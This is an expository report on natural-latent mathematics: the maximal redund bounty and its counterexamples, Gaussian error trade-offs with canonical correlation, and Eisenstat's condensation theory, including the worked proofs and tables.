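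A Lean proof for any number of observables followed, and its author credited it primarily to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The theorem gives a constant for each number of observables, not a single constant for all of them. Comparing these constants requires care because the number of redundancy errors in the sum also grows with the number of observables. In the example of 1000 flips, the weak errors of the bias add up to about 0.7 bits and the strong errors to about 4,100 bits.

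The proof's author had read the formal statement and definitions and was happy with them. When somebody asked how the theorem measured errors, the author noticed that it covered only weak redundancy, although they had meant to prove the strong form. The mistake shows that reading a formal statement is a weaker check than deriving an independently written version from it, as someone had done for Lorell's theorem.

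The author then extended the proof to every case from dropping one observable to dropping all but one. The intermediate cases are useful for data such as die rolls, where half the observations are enough for a good estimate but one is not.

One can still combine such data into two large groups, as in the earlier examples. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* describes strong redundancy over every roll as "way more than we need" for showing that two agents' latents contain the same information. With two groups, the theorem for pairs applies, and its constant of less than 7 doesn't depend on the number of rolls in each group. But the resulting latent only has to account for the connection between the two groups, so it can leave rolls within a group dependent on each other. The theorem for many observables also limits the dependence among those rolls.

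## The May 2025 bounty on maximal redunds and its counterexamples

The first conjecture applies only to observables that have a natural latent. On 6 May 2025, about two weeks after posting it, Wentworth and Lorell published *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, which offers a bounty on a broader conjecture. They conjectured that any two observables X1 and X2 have a maximal redund, which is a redund that contains nearly all the information the other redunds contain.

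By the translation theorem, any latent of Bob's that mediates between X1 and X2 determines every deterministic redund. A maximal redund is appealing because it would combine all these redunds in one variable, giving Alice a single summary of everything she could be sure of expressing in Bob's terms.

### What the conjecture requires

Fix an error limit ε. A variable Γ counts as a redund if I(Γ;X1|X2) and I(Γ;X2|X1) are both at most ε. The conjecture is that for every pair X1, X2 and every ε, there is a variable Ω that meets three conditions:

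- Redundancy: I(Ω;X1|X2) ≤ Cε and I(Ω;X2|X1) ≤ Cε.
- Maximality: I(X;Γ|Ω) ≤ Cε for every redund Γ with error at most ε. Here X is the pair (X1, X2), so once Ω is known, Γ gives almost no further information about the observables.
- Near-determinism: H(Ω|X) ≤ Cε, so Ω contains almost no noise of its own.

Wentworth and Lorell allowed a separate limit for each condition. Using one constant C for all of them keeps the notation short and makes no difference to what follows.

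A single Ω has to work for every Γ. If one could choose Ω after seeing Γ, the obvious choice would be Γ itself with its noise removed, and the conjecture would be a very weak claim.

One reader wrote out this order in the comments and suggested combining all the redunds into one list. Somebody replied that this was the right idea and worked in the exact case, but that in the approximate case the list would contain far more noise than any single redund. The redundancy errors of the list's entries can also add up, and both counterexamples rely on this.

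### What the $1,000 was for

Proving this conjecture with reasonable error bounds would have earned $500. A good enough solution would also have earned the $500 bounty on the first conjecture. In August 2025, when Wentworth and Lorell believed they had proved the first conjecture themselves, they edited the post to reduce the total to $500.

The terms were otherwise similar to those of the April bounty, including possible part payment for a thorough counterexample. All the errors had to scale with ε, and a factor of two or three would "definitely suffice". Wentworth and Lorell said they might divide the money among people who posted important intermediate steps.

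Wentworth and Lorell had treated the conjecture as a low priority for a while. They expected it to settle the first conjecture, lead to a new version of the telephone theorem, and make natural latents easier to compute numerically.

### The exact case and Gács–Körner common information

When ε = 0, the conjecture is true, and the maximal redund is the block label B from the exact case of the first conjecture. Either observable determines B, so B is itself an exact redund without noise. Any exact redund Γ has the same distribution throughout each block of connected values, so given B, the observables carry no further information about Γ, and I(X;Γ|B) = 0. This argument doesn't require any variable to mediate.

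Information theorists have known about this label since 1973, when Gács and Körner asked how much two people can agree on without communicating. Alice sees X1 and Bob sees X2, and each applies a function to what they see. If their results must always match, the block label is the most informative result they can both compute. Its entropy, H(B), is the Gács–Körner common information of X1 and X2.

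*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* connects this quantity to natural latents. The post cites a textbook theorem that any latent with zero redundancy error gets all its information about the observables through the block label, so the exact case of the bounty problem was already a standard result.

The post also shows how fragile the quantity is. Let X1 be a fair bit, and let X2 be a copy of it, except that a fresh coin toss occasionally replaces the copy:

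| Chance of replacement | Gács–Körner common information | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 1% | 0 | 0.955 bits |
| 10% | 0 | 0.714 bits |

With the slightest noise, every combination of values becomes possible and the table turns into a single block. In the comments, the post's author gives the example of two cameras in a room with an elephant, one showing its front and the other its back. Each feed gives a lot of information about the other, but only constant functions of the two feeds are certain to agree.

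The bounty problem amounts to finding a version of Gács–Körner common information that tolerates such noise. One commenter in the thread reached the same conclusion after running into "basically the same problem" in their own work. They had spent a while on it and doubted there was an easy solution.

The exact case also has another easy argument. If the exact deterministic redund with the most entropy is paired with any other, either observable still determines the pair, so the pair is also a redund and can't have more entropy than the first one. The first redund must therefore already determine the second. *Maximum redund=Maximal redund, Minimum mediator=Minimal mediator, & Naturality=Shrinking regimes of tradeoffs* equates maximum and maximal redunds in its title. The argument fails for approximate redunds because the pair may exceed the error limit even though neither member does.

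### Why the conjecture would have settled the first one

Suppose the conjecture were true, and let Λ be a stochastic natural latent with error ε. Then the maximal redund Ω would be a deterministic natural latent. The redundancy half takes one line:

H(Ω|X2) = I(Ω;X1|X2) + H(Ω|X1,X2) ≤ 2Cε

and the same goes for H(Ω|X1). For mediation, note that Λ is itself a redund with error ε, so by maximality Ω contains nearly all its information about the observables. Hence

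I(X1;X2|Ω) ≤ I(X1;Λ|Ω) + I(X1;X2|Λ,Ω) ≤ Cε + I(X1;X2|Λ,Ω)

I(X1;X2|Λ,Ω) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Ω|X2) ≤ ε + 2Cε

The mediation error of Ω is at most (3C+1)ε, or 7ε if C = 2. A commenter in the thread had argued for the same implication but felt "pretty shaky" about some steps.

If the maximal redund conjecture is false, it cannot be used to prove the first conjecture, but the first conjecture can still be true. The machine-checked proof of August 2026 shows that it is.

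In fact, a maximal redund does exist wherever a good natural latent exists. Let Δ be a deterministic natural latent with error δ that is a function of the observables, and let Γ be any redund with error ε. The algebra in *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, which shows that a mediator determines every redund, needs only small changes to give

I(X;Γ|Δ) = I(X1;Γ|Δ) + I(X2;Γ|X1,Δ) ≤ (δ + ε) + ε

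So Δ is a maximal redund, with a maximality error of at most δ + 2ε. The conjecture can fail badly only for observables without a good natural latent. This limits the consequences, because the translation theorem doesn't cover those cases anyway.

### A string that is sometimes erased

Grisha Pochuev posted a counterexample in the bounty thread, with a preprint and code. In it, X1 is a string S of n fair random bits. X2 is the same string, except that with probability ε the whole string is erased, leaving a blank.

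Each single bit of S is a redund with error ε. Somebody who has seen X1 knows the bit, so X2 adds nothing. Somebody who has seen X2 also knows the bit unless X2 is blank, in which case they are missing one bit of information. On average they are missing ε bits:

I(S_j;X1|X2) = ε and I(S_j;X2|X1) = 0

A maximal redund must contain nearly all the information in each of these n bits. The natural candidate is the whole string, but its redundancy error is nε, because somebody who sees a blank X2 is missing all n bits. Pochuev argued that maximality forces Ω to keep information about all n bits even when X2 is blank, so every maximal redund has an error of order nε and no fixed constant C is enough.

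His conclusion is right, but the figure of nε holds only for short strings. For long ones there is a cheaper choice, a copy of X2. It satisfies the maximality condition with an error of at most ε for any pair of observables, because

I(X;Γ|X2) = I(X1;Γ|X2) ≤ ε

is exactly what it means for Γ to be a redund. Its only other error is the uncertainty that someone who has seen X1 has about X2. They know what the string was but not whether an erasure occurred, which leaves h(ε) bits, where h is again the entropy of a bit that is 1 with the given probability. This doesn't depend on the length of the string. For n = 1000, the two copies compare as follows:

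| Chance of erasure, ε | Error of a copy of X1 | Error of a copy of X2 | Cheaper copy's error ÷ ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 bits | 0.081 bits | 8.1 |
| 1 in 1000 | 1 bit | 0.011 bits | 11.4 |
| 1 in a million | 0.001 bits | 0.00002 bits | 21.4 |

For small ε, h(ε) is about ε(log2(1/ε) + 1.44), so the copy of X1 has the smaller error only while n is below roughly log2(1/ε). The last column still grows without limit as erasures become rarer, which would refute the Cε bound if no other variable has a much smaller error than these two copies.

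To rule that out, suppose Ω satisfies maximality with error Cε. Then H(S_j|Ω) ≤ Cε for every bit S_j, so the best guess of S_j from Ω is wrong with probability at most Cε/2. Now consider only the cases where X2 is blank.

- Suppose that for some bit, the guess is wrong at least a quarter of the time in these cases. Wrong guesses are very rare overall, so a wrong guess is strong evidence of an erasure, and anyone who has seen X1 can tell when the guess is wrong. Ω therefore gives them information about X2, and I(Ω;X2|X1) is at least ε × [¼ log2(2/(Cε)) − 0.81].
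- Otherwise, the guess is right more than three quarters of the time for every bit, even when X2 is blank. Ω then contains at least 0.19 bits of information about each of n bits that someone with a blank X2 is missing, and I(Ω;X1|X2) is at least 0.19nε.

Either way, one redundancy error exceeds Cε once ε is small enough and the string is long enough. For the factor of three that Wentworth and Lorell mentioned, a 16-bit string with a 1 in 100,000 chance of erasure is enough. The argument doesn't use the near-determinism condition, so allowing Ω to be noisy doesn't help, as Pochuev also pointed out.

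However, the example doesn't rule out a weaker theorem. As ε goes to zero, the error of the copy of X2 does too, though more slowly, and it is never more than 2√ε. So at this error limit, the example is compatible with a bound of 2√ε for strings of any length. Pochuev called his result a counterexample to the "dimension-free linear formulation", meaning a bound of the form Cε whose constant doesn't depend on the size of the observables. It was up to Wentworth and Lorell to judge whether a square-root bound would have counted as reasonable.

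### Many noisy pairs of bits

An earlier comment under *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem* sketches a counterexample that rules out more. It starts with a "toxic piece of shared information", in which something the observables share can't be separated from something only one of them has. If such pieces exist, many independent ones can be combined. Each piece alone gives an acceptable redund, but a maximal redund has to cover all of them, so it also includes the private part of each.

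The commenter's example is the noisy channel that Harwood and Gillen later used. It consists of n independent pairs of bits. In pair j, the first bit a_j is fair, and the second bit b_j is a copy of a_j that is wrong with probability p. X1 is all the first bits, and X2 is all the second bits. They are like two scans of the same grid of random black and white squares that disagree on a few squares.

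The comment gives the mutual information of one pair as p log2 p + (1−p) log2(1−p). That can't be right, since this expression is never positive. The correct value is

I(a_j;b_j) = 1 − h(p)

The slip doesn't affect the rest of the sketch, which needs only that b_j leaves h(p) bits of uncertainty about a_j. Each a_j is therefore a redund with error ε = h(p). A copy of X1 contains all these redunds, but its redundancy error is nε.

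The commenter acknowledged that this doesn't show that every maximal redund does so badly. Some other variable might remove nearly all the private information while losing hardly any of the shared information. Finishing the proof requires showing that removing private information always loses some shared information, at a rate that makes the total grow with n. The commenter thought it intuitively obvious that no such variable exists, but expected a proof to be annoying and gave it low priority. They linked to an attempt by OpenAI's o3 that looked right at a glance, but they hadn't verified it because they were tired of searching for a possible bad step.

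### Adding up the errors over independent pairs

The gap can be closed. The calculation below does not come from the thread, and it relies only on standard inequalities.

Because the pairs are independent, the redundancy errors of any Ω are at least the sums of its errors on the separate pairs:

I(Ω;X1|X2) ≥ Σ I(Ω;a_j|b_j)

I(Ω;X2|X1) ≥ Σ I(Ω;b_j|a_j)

To prove the first line, we use the chain rule to split the left side into n terms, one for each first bit a_j. Before Ω is known, the other pairs don't help predict a_j, so the uncertainty about it is H(a_j|b_j), as on the right. After Ω is known, the other pairs may help, which can only lower the remaining uncertainty. Learning Ω therefore reduces the uncertainty on the left by at least as much as on the right.

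We now need to show that each pair adds at least some fixed amount. Suppose one pair added nothing to either sum. Its first term would be zero, so Ω would have the same distribution whether the pair was (0,0) or (1,0), which share a second bit. Its second term would also be zero, so Ω would have the same distribution for (1,0) and (1,1). Ω would then have the same distribution for (0,0) and (1,1), which together account for nearly all cases, so it would barely help in guessing a_j. But maximality requires the guess to be nearly always right.

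Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the difference between two distributions by their KL divergence, turns this into a number. Let β be the maximality error and suppose that β < 1 − p. Then for each pair

I(Ω;a_j|b_j) + I(Ω;b_j|a_j) ≥ 1.44 p(1−p) (1 − β/(1−p))²

The right side is positive and doesn't depend on n, so the two redundancy errors of Ω add up to at least n times this amount.

For example, if p is 0.001, then ε is 0.0114 bits. Suppose we allow a maximality error of half a bit, more than 40 times ε. With 6,000 pairs, at least one redundancy error of Ω then exceeds one bit. It keeps growing as we add pairs, while the error of each single redund stays at 0.0114 bits.

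This excludes every bound that depends only on ε and goes to zero as ε does, including 2√ε. Given such a bound, one can choose p small enough that the bound is below half a bit, then hold p fixed and add pairs until the redundancy errors exceed the bound. Only a bound that grows with the size of the observables could still hold. Wentworth and Lorell judge counterexamples by how thoroughly they rule out similar theorems, and by that test the noisy pairs with the gap closed are the stronger of the two.

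The same stacking can't refute the first conjecture, which compares two latents of the same system. If we put n independent copies of a system side by side, along with n copies of its stochastic natural latent, that latent's errors grow n-fold, and so does the error the conjecture allows for the deterministic latent. The maximal redund conjecture instead compares a variable that must cover the whole system with redunds that may each cover only a small part of it. The error this conjecture allows stays the same as the system grows.

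### No verdict and no recorded payment

Pochuev asked Wentworth and Lorell whether they agreed with his argument and how they assessed it under the terms for counterexamples. The thread contains no reply from either of them and no mention of a payment. When Lorell announced the proof of the first conjecture in August 2026, a commenter asked whether there was any progress on redunds, including a new way of stating the conjecture. Lorell answered the commenter's other questions but not that one.

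The second conjecture has a valid counterexample, which the conjecture's authors haven't publicly acknowledged. The argument about the erased string is short enough to check by hand, so the conclusion doesn't depend on their verdict. Whether the counterexample earns any money is up to them, because they said only that they might pay for one.

### Letting the errors grow with the shared information

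The commenter who sketched the noisy pairs also proposed some repairs. They suggested that it was unfair to hold a maximal redund to the same limit as a single copied bit, because it captures much more shared information. One could let the limit grow with the amount shared, which the comment measures by

SH(Ω) = H(Ω) − H(Ω|X) − (the larger redundancy error of Ω)

This is the entropy of Ω without its noise and its private information. One could instead define a redund by its purity, SH(Γ)/H(Γ), the fraction of its entropy that is shared. The commenter wondered whether to leave noise out of the denominator too.

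This handles both counterexamples. A single bit of the erased string has the same purity as the whole string, 1 − ε. In the noisy pairs, one copied bit has the same purity as all n of them, 1 − h(p). The idea also fits the batches of coin flips, where the error of the bias stays at half a bit while the information the batches share keeps growing.

But changing the redundancy limit alone creates a new problem. Suppose X1 and X2 share 99 bits, and X1 also has 1000 private bits. The 99 shared bits plus any one private bit form a redund that is 99% pure, and there are 1000 such redunds. If a maximal redund has to contain nearly all the information in each, it must include all the private bits, and its purity falls to 9%. The sensible choice is the 99 shared bits alone, which omit one bit from each redund. So the allowed maximality error must also grow with the size of the redund. Nobody in the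 thread stated such a version precisely or tried to prove it.

The commenter also suggested restricting the conjecture to variables whose structure is approximately a sparse hierarchical graph, which they hoped physics tends to produce. Many systems may have this structure. But two noisy recordings of many independent details are not unusual, and a restricted conjecture would have to exclude them or explain why the details are not really independent.

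Before finding the counterexample, the same commenter had proposed a numerical test, which involved building a wide variety of distributions and, for each, training a function Ω to have as much entropy as possible within the error limits. The next step was to train many redunds to be as different as possible from Ω or from each other, and check whether Ω still accounted for all of them. Nobody reported running the test. On small systems, the results might well have been reassuring, since a copy of X1 meets a limit of 3ε when there are three noisy pairs or fewer. The failure becomes severe only as the number of pairs grows.

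### Redundant information outside alignment research

Information theorists had met similar obstacles long before the bounty. Gács and Körner's work shows that two variables cannot, in general, be split into three parts, one private to each and one shared, with the shared part containing exactly their mutual information. For example, two noisy copies of a bit have plenty of mutual information, but no separate part of either copy contains it.

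Researchers have more often studied how much of the information that X1 and X2 each give about a third variable Y is the same. An early measure took the smaller of the two amounts. It tends to be too high, because X1 and X2 can each remove one bit of uncertainty about Y without removing the same bit. One proposed replacement builds on the Gács–Körner label, but it was not generally accepted by 2015. The pessimistic commenter had this history in mind when they described the field as having only special cases and ad hoc definitions.

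Another participant linked to an impossibility result in this area that they thought was probably relevant. The reply was that it didn't apply directly, because a maximal redund only has to contain what other redunds contain, so it may omit any redundancy that no variable can capture. That distinction is sound, but the noisy pairs show that even this weaker requirement is too strong, because a separate variable captures each piece but no single variable captures them all with acceptable error.

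The closest precedent comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in a string by the length of the shortest program that produces it. There, one string counts as part of another if a short program can compute the first from the second. A string that is part of both x and y corresponds to a redund, and a greatest lower bound of x and y, which contains every common part, corresponds to a maximal redund. In 2002, mathematicians constructed two sequences of strings that have no greatest lower bound.

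## Results that came without a bounty: exact costs and condensation

People also studied two questions that neither bounty covered: how small the errors of a natural latent can be for a given pair of observables, and how a mind should organise many latents at once. A LessWrong series gives the smallest possible errors for one family of distributions. In a 2025 paper, Sam Eisenstat proposed condensation, a theory of how to store information so that answering each question requires as little of it as possible. He and others built on that paper in 2026.

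### Two thermometers in one room

*Gaussian Natural Latents*, which introduces the series, argues that theorems about abstraction in general are hard even to state because the main quantities have no explicit formulas. It proposes starting, as physicists do, with a case simple enough to solve, in which the observables have a joint Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in several dimensions). Averages and covariances determine such a distribution completely, so every error can be written as an explicit formula.

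The simplest case has two observables with correlation ρ. Suppose two thermometers in the same room each show the true temperature plus an independent error, and the temperature accounts for 90% of the variance of each reading. Then ρ = 0.9, and the readings share

I(X1;X2) = −½ log2(1 − ρ²) = 1.198 bits

No exact natural latent exists here. An exact redund can carry information only if the observables have a maximal correlation of 1, and the maximal correlation of two Gaussian variables is ρ.

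The true temperature mediates exactly, but it has redundancy errors. The second reading divides the variance that remains after the first by 1 + ρ, so each error is

½ log2(1 + ρ) = 0.463 bits

The error grows as the thermometers get better. It rises to half a bit as ρ approaches 1 and drops to zero only when the readings are identical. The two batches of coin flips had the same half-bit error, and in both cases it becomes small relative to the information shared.

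When the thermometers are poor, a constant latent does better than the temperature. At ρ = 0.5, each redundancy error for the temperature is 0.292 bits, while the constant latent's only error is the 0.208 bits that the readings share.

### The exact trade-off between the errors

A latent can have smaller redundancy errors if it leaves some of the correlation unexplained. For any latent and any distribution, the chain rule gives

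I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1) = I(Λ;X1,X2) − I(X1;X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ)

The left side is the sum of the redundancy errors. For the identity of the trick coin, the right side is 0.742 − 0.320 + 0 = 0.422 bits, as in the table at the start of this report.

For a fixed mediation error, the best latent therefore contains the least information about the observables. Aaron Wyner studied this minimum in 1975 for latents that mediate exactly, and it is now called the Wyner common information. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* calculates it for a fair bit and a copy that is wrong 10% of the time. The two bits share 0.531 bits of information, but a latent that mediates exactly must contain at least 0.873 bits of information about them. Its redundancy errors must therefore add up to at least the difference, 0.342 bits.

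For Gaussian variables, Erixhen Sula and Michael Gastpar had already solved the version that allows some mediation error. The series translates their solution into natural latents. Let m be the mediation error one is willing to accept, and let r be the correlation at which two Gaussian variables share exactly m bits:

r = √(1 − 2^(−2m))

Then, for m up to I(X1;X2), the larger redundancy error of any latent is at least

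½ log2( (1 + ρ) / (1 + r) )

and some latent attains this value on both conditions. Once that latent is known, the readings still have a correlation of r. The thermometers with ρ = 0.9 have these options, in bits:

| Mediation error | Smallest possible redundancy error, each |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.463 |
| 0.01 | 0.383 |
| 0.1 | 0.241 |
| 0.183 | 0.183 |
| 0.5 | 0.077 |
| 1.198 | 0 |

The first hundredth of a bit of mediation error is the best bargain, since it lowers each redundancy error by 0.08 bits. The last row is a constant latent. All three errors are equal at

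½ log2( (1 + ρ)² / (1 + 2ρ) )

which is the lowest possible value of the largest error. It rises towards ½ log2(4/3), or about 0.208 bits, as the readings become nearly identical.

### What the formula adds to a universal constant

The theorem with a constant below 7 limits how much worse the best deterministic latent can be than the best stochastic one, but both could have large errors. The Gaussian formula gives the total error of the best stochastic latent, which is about 0.62 bits for two nearly identical readings. If the readings are finely rounded to finitely many values, the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error below about 4.4 bits. The formula implies that no deterministic latent can have a total error much below 0.62 bits.

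This helps to judge the earlier gas example, where the temperature rounded to the nearest millionth of a degree has a largest error of 0.6 bits. Two large portions of gas are much like two excellent thermometers, so no latent should have a largest error much below 0.2 bits. Rounding by hand therefore comes within a factor of about three of the smallest possible error.

The series also claims that the trade-off curve settles the April 2025 conjecture for Gaussian observables, with errors at most proportional to those of the stochastic latent. The author left the proof for a later post and did not claim the $500. The claim is plausible for two Gaussian observables. When their correlation is weak, a constant is almost as good as the best stochastic latent. When it is strong, every latent has an appreciable error, and the errors of a suitably rounded observable stay below a fixed number of bits.

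That argument would not have led to the general proof. Gaussian variables never produce a case like the fire alarm, where two observables very rarely disagree and a natural latent's error can be arbitrarily close to zero.

### Canonical correlation analysis and the waterline

Canonical correlation analysis, a statistical method Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936, extends these results to observables with many components. Given two sets of measurements, it finds one weighted combination of each set so that the two combinations are as strongly correlated as possible. It then finds the next most correlated pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

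*High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2023) describes the method as a search for a common signal in two noisy data sets. *Canonical Correlation Analysis (CCA)* (2014) uses it to guess a hidden variable when both data sets are noisy linear functions of it. This is the thermometer example with more components. For Gaussian data, the pairs are independent of each other, so we can apply the formula to each pair and add the errors.

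One then has to decide how to divide the permitted mediation error among the pairs. The best latent lowers every strong correlation to the same level r, which the series calls the waterline, and ignores every pair whose correlation is already below it. The waterline solves

Σ −½ log2( 1 − min(ρi, r)² ) = m

where ρi is the correlation of pair i and m is now the total mediation error.

Suppose two weather stations have correlations of 0.95 for temperature, 0.7 for humidity and 0.4 for wind, and these three variables are independent. The waterline that minimizes the sum of all the errors is always one half, because at that point a small change in r changes the mediation and redundancy errors by equal and opposite amounts. The best latent then includes temperature and humidity and leaves out wind.

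Correlations between observers usually weaken with distance. As they weaken, the number of components in the shared latent falls in steps, but each component fades before it disappears. With the waterline at one half, the latent contains 1.85 bits about temperature when the correlation is 0.95, 0.21 bits at 0.6 and only 0.02 bits at 0.51. *Gaussian Natural Latents* is therefore only half right to infer that shared concepts lose one component at a time instead of blurring. Anyone who looks for this effect in neural networks should expect gradual fading as well as steps.

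The author wanted to give the natural abstraction programme theorems that others could build on. They acknowledge that the world is not even approximately Gaussian. They checked their numbers with short scripts. The posts mention no language models or proof checkers.

### Condensation and the information desk

Condensation describes a whole system of latents, whereas the Gaussian series concerns a single one. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it with an information desk whose clerks answer questions from notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible.

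This makes it useful to put shared material in one place. For example, fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so a separate notebook on differential equations saves space whenever somebody asks about both subjects.

In the probabilistic version, the questions are variables X1, …, Xn and the notebooks are latents. There is one latent ΛA for every group A of questions, though many of these latents can be empty. Anyone must be able to work out each X exactly from the latents whose groups include it. The conditioned score for a set of questions B is the sum of

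H( ΛA | all latents whose groups contain A and more )

over every group A that overlaps B. The conditioning reflects the fact that a clerk who fetches a specialised notebook always has the more general ones too. The score can't be lower than H(XB), the joint entropy of the answers. A condensation is perfect if the score equals that entropy for every B.

The two strings that share their first k bits have a perfect condensation. With k = 10, the number of bits a clerk must fetch depends on the arrangement:

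| Arrangement | For the first string | For both strings |
|---|---|---|
| Shared half in one notebook, each private half in its own | 20 | 30 |
| Everything in one notebook | 30 | 30 |
| Each whole string in its own notebook | 20 | 40 |

The second arrangement is optimal for ordinary compression, since 30 bits is the shortest possible record of both strings. But the clerk has to fetch all 30 bits to answer any question. *Condensation and Relevance* calls the property this arrangement lacks local relevance, meaning that a small part of the stored information is enough to answer a typical question.

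### When two condensations correspond

Eisenstat's main result is about two agents, Alice and Bob, who organise the same questions independently. If both condensations are perfect, then for every group A, Alice's latent for A and all her more general latents together determine Bob's corresponding latents, and vice versa.

The more general latents have to be included, as the example of the strings shows. Bob could store the XOR of each private half with the shared half, and his condensation would still be perfect. His private notebooks would then look random to someone who had only Alice's private notebooks, but anyone who also had the shared notebook could convert between his and hers.

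For imperfect condensations, Eisenstat's objectivity theorem bounds the uncertainty about one agent's latents given a suitable collection of the other's. That collection can be somewhat larger than in the exact case, because some of the information may be in neighbouring latents. The bound also depends on how far the latents depart from the ideal pattern of independence, as measured by conditional mutual informations.

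*Elementary Condensation* summarises the forty-page paper as claiming that there is a right answer to which concepts are in the data. That is true only relative to a list of questions and only if a good condensation exists, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

### Where condensation and natural latents agree

Gillen, who had helped to find the flaw in the August 2025 proof, worked out the mathematical relation between the theories with a colleague, Chiang, during a research residency. They published it in March 2026. The case of two observables shows how close the theories are. A perfect condensation satisfies

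H(Λ12) + H(Λ1|Λ12) = H(X1)

H(Λ12) + H(Λ2|Λ12) = H(X2)

H(Λ12) + H(Λ1|Λ12) + H(Λ2|Λ12) = H(X1,X2)

where Λ12 is the shared notebook. By the first line, Λ12 and Λ1 together have no more entropy than X1. Since they determine X1, X1 must also determine them, so H(Λ12|X1) = 0. The same argument applies to X2. Adding the first two lines and subtracting the third gives H(Λ12) = I(X1;X2), so the shared notebook contains everything the observables have in common and the mediation error is zero. Λ12 is therefore an exact deterministic natural latent.

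This carries over to small errors. If no score exceeds its minimum by more than ε, the shared notebook is a deterministic natural latent with error at most ε. Conversely, if we put a deterministic natural latent with error ε in the shared notebook and X1 and X2 in the private ones, no score exceeds its minimum by more than 2ε.

The exact costs therefore apply to condensation too. For two nearly identical thermometers with finely rounded readings, every condensation exceeds the minimum by about 0.2 bits or more for at least one set of questions.

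### Where they differ

With more observables, condensation describes more structure. For example, points might be scattered in several clusters that all have the same shape and are arranged in groups. A condensation has one latent for the shape, which contributes to every point, as well as one for each group's centre and one for each cluster's centre. A weak natural latent over all the points combines all of these into a single variable. We can build a weak natural latent for any set of observables by combining every latent that contributes to more than one of them. This latent also satisfies strong redundancy if almost none of the shared information belongs only to smaller subsets of the observables.

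This partly answers Chan, Lang and Jenner's objection that the definition of redundant information doesn't divide that information into individual concepts. Condensation separates quantities that affect different sets of observables, such as the temperature of a gear and the temperature of the room. But if every patch of the gear reveals both its temperature and its rotation speed, the two belong in the same notebook and condensation can't separate them.

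Condensation also keeps latents that contribute to only one observable, which natural latents exclude. The exact theorem about condensation requires more of Bob than the guarantee that Wentworth and Lorell proved. In their guarantee, his latent only has to mediate, and Alice can then translate hers into his terms. The condensation theorem requires both agents to organise everything perfectly, and both agents can then translate.

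Both theories assume that the agents divide the world into the same variables. Demski prefers to treat these variables as questions of interest rather than raw observations, since dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual scheme. This makes the assumption explicit, but a person and an AI system may still be interested in different questions.

### Eisenstat's open problems

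Perfect condensation is too strict for most data because each observable alone must reveal every latent that contributes to it. In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat proposes "almost perfect condensation", where a latent must only be nearly recoverable from a large enough share of the observables it affects. The latents must also be limited in number and approximately follow the right pattern of independence.

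Eisenstat's example uses a collection of biased dice. Each observation is the sum of one roll from each of two dice, so no single observation reveals a bias, but many together do. If two almost perfect condensations have latents that affect sufficiently different sets of observations, those latents correspond one to one. Otherwise, a small set of one agent's latents determines each of the other's. Eisenstat says he can prove theorems like these, but the post contains no proofs.

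A random walk shows why the weaker correspondence matters. Alice can record the walker's position at the halfway point. Given that position, the two halves of the walk are independent, and she can divide each half in the same way. Bob can do the same with different cutting points. Both choices are valid, but their latents don't match one to one. Eisenstat expects a few of Bob's latents to give a good estimate of each of Alice's. He would like to know whether this is the best possible result, and whether anything similar holds for models of magnets near their critical temperature, which have structure at every scale.

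Eisenstat credits Kaarel Hänni and James Cook with some of the ideas behind the programme. The post mentions no language models or proof checkers. He offers no money, but asks people who make a serious effort on a problem to contact him. One of his questions was how the new conditions relate to the scores. A participant in the Iliad fellowship has since worked on this question and reports that a low conditioned score is the stronger requirement.
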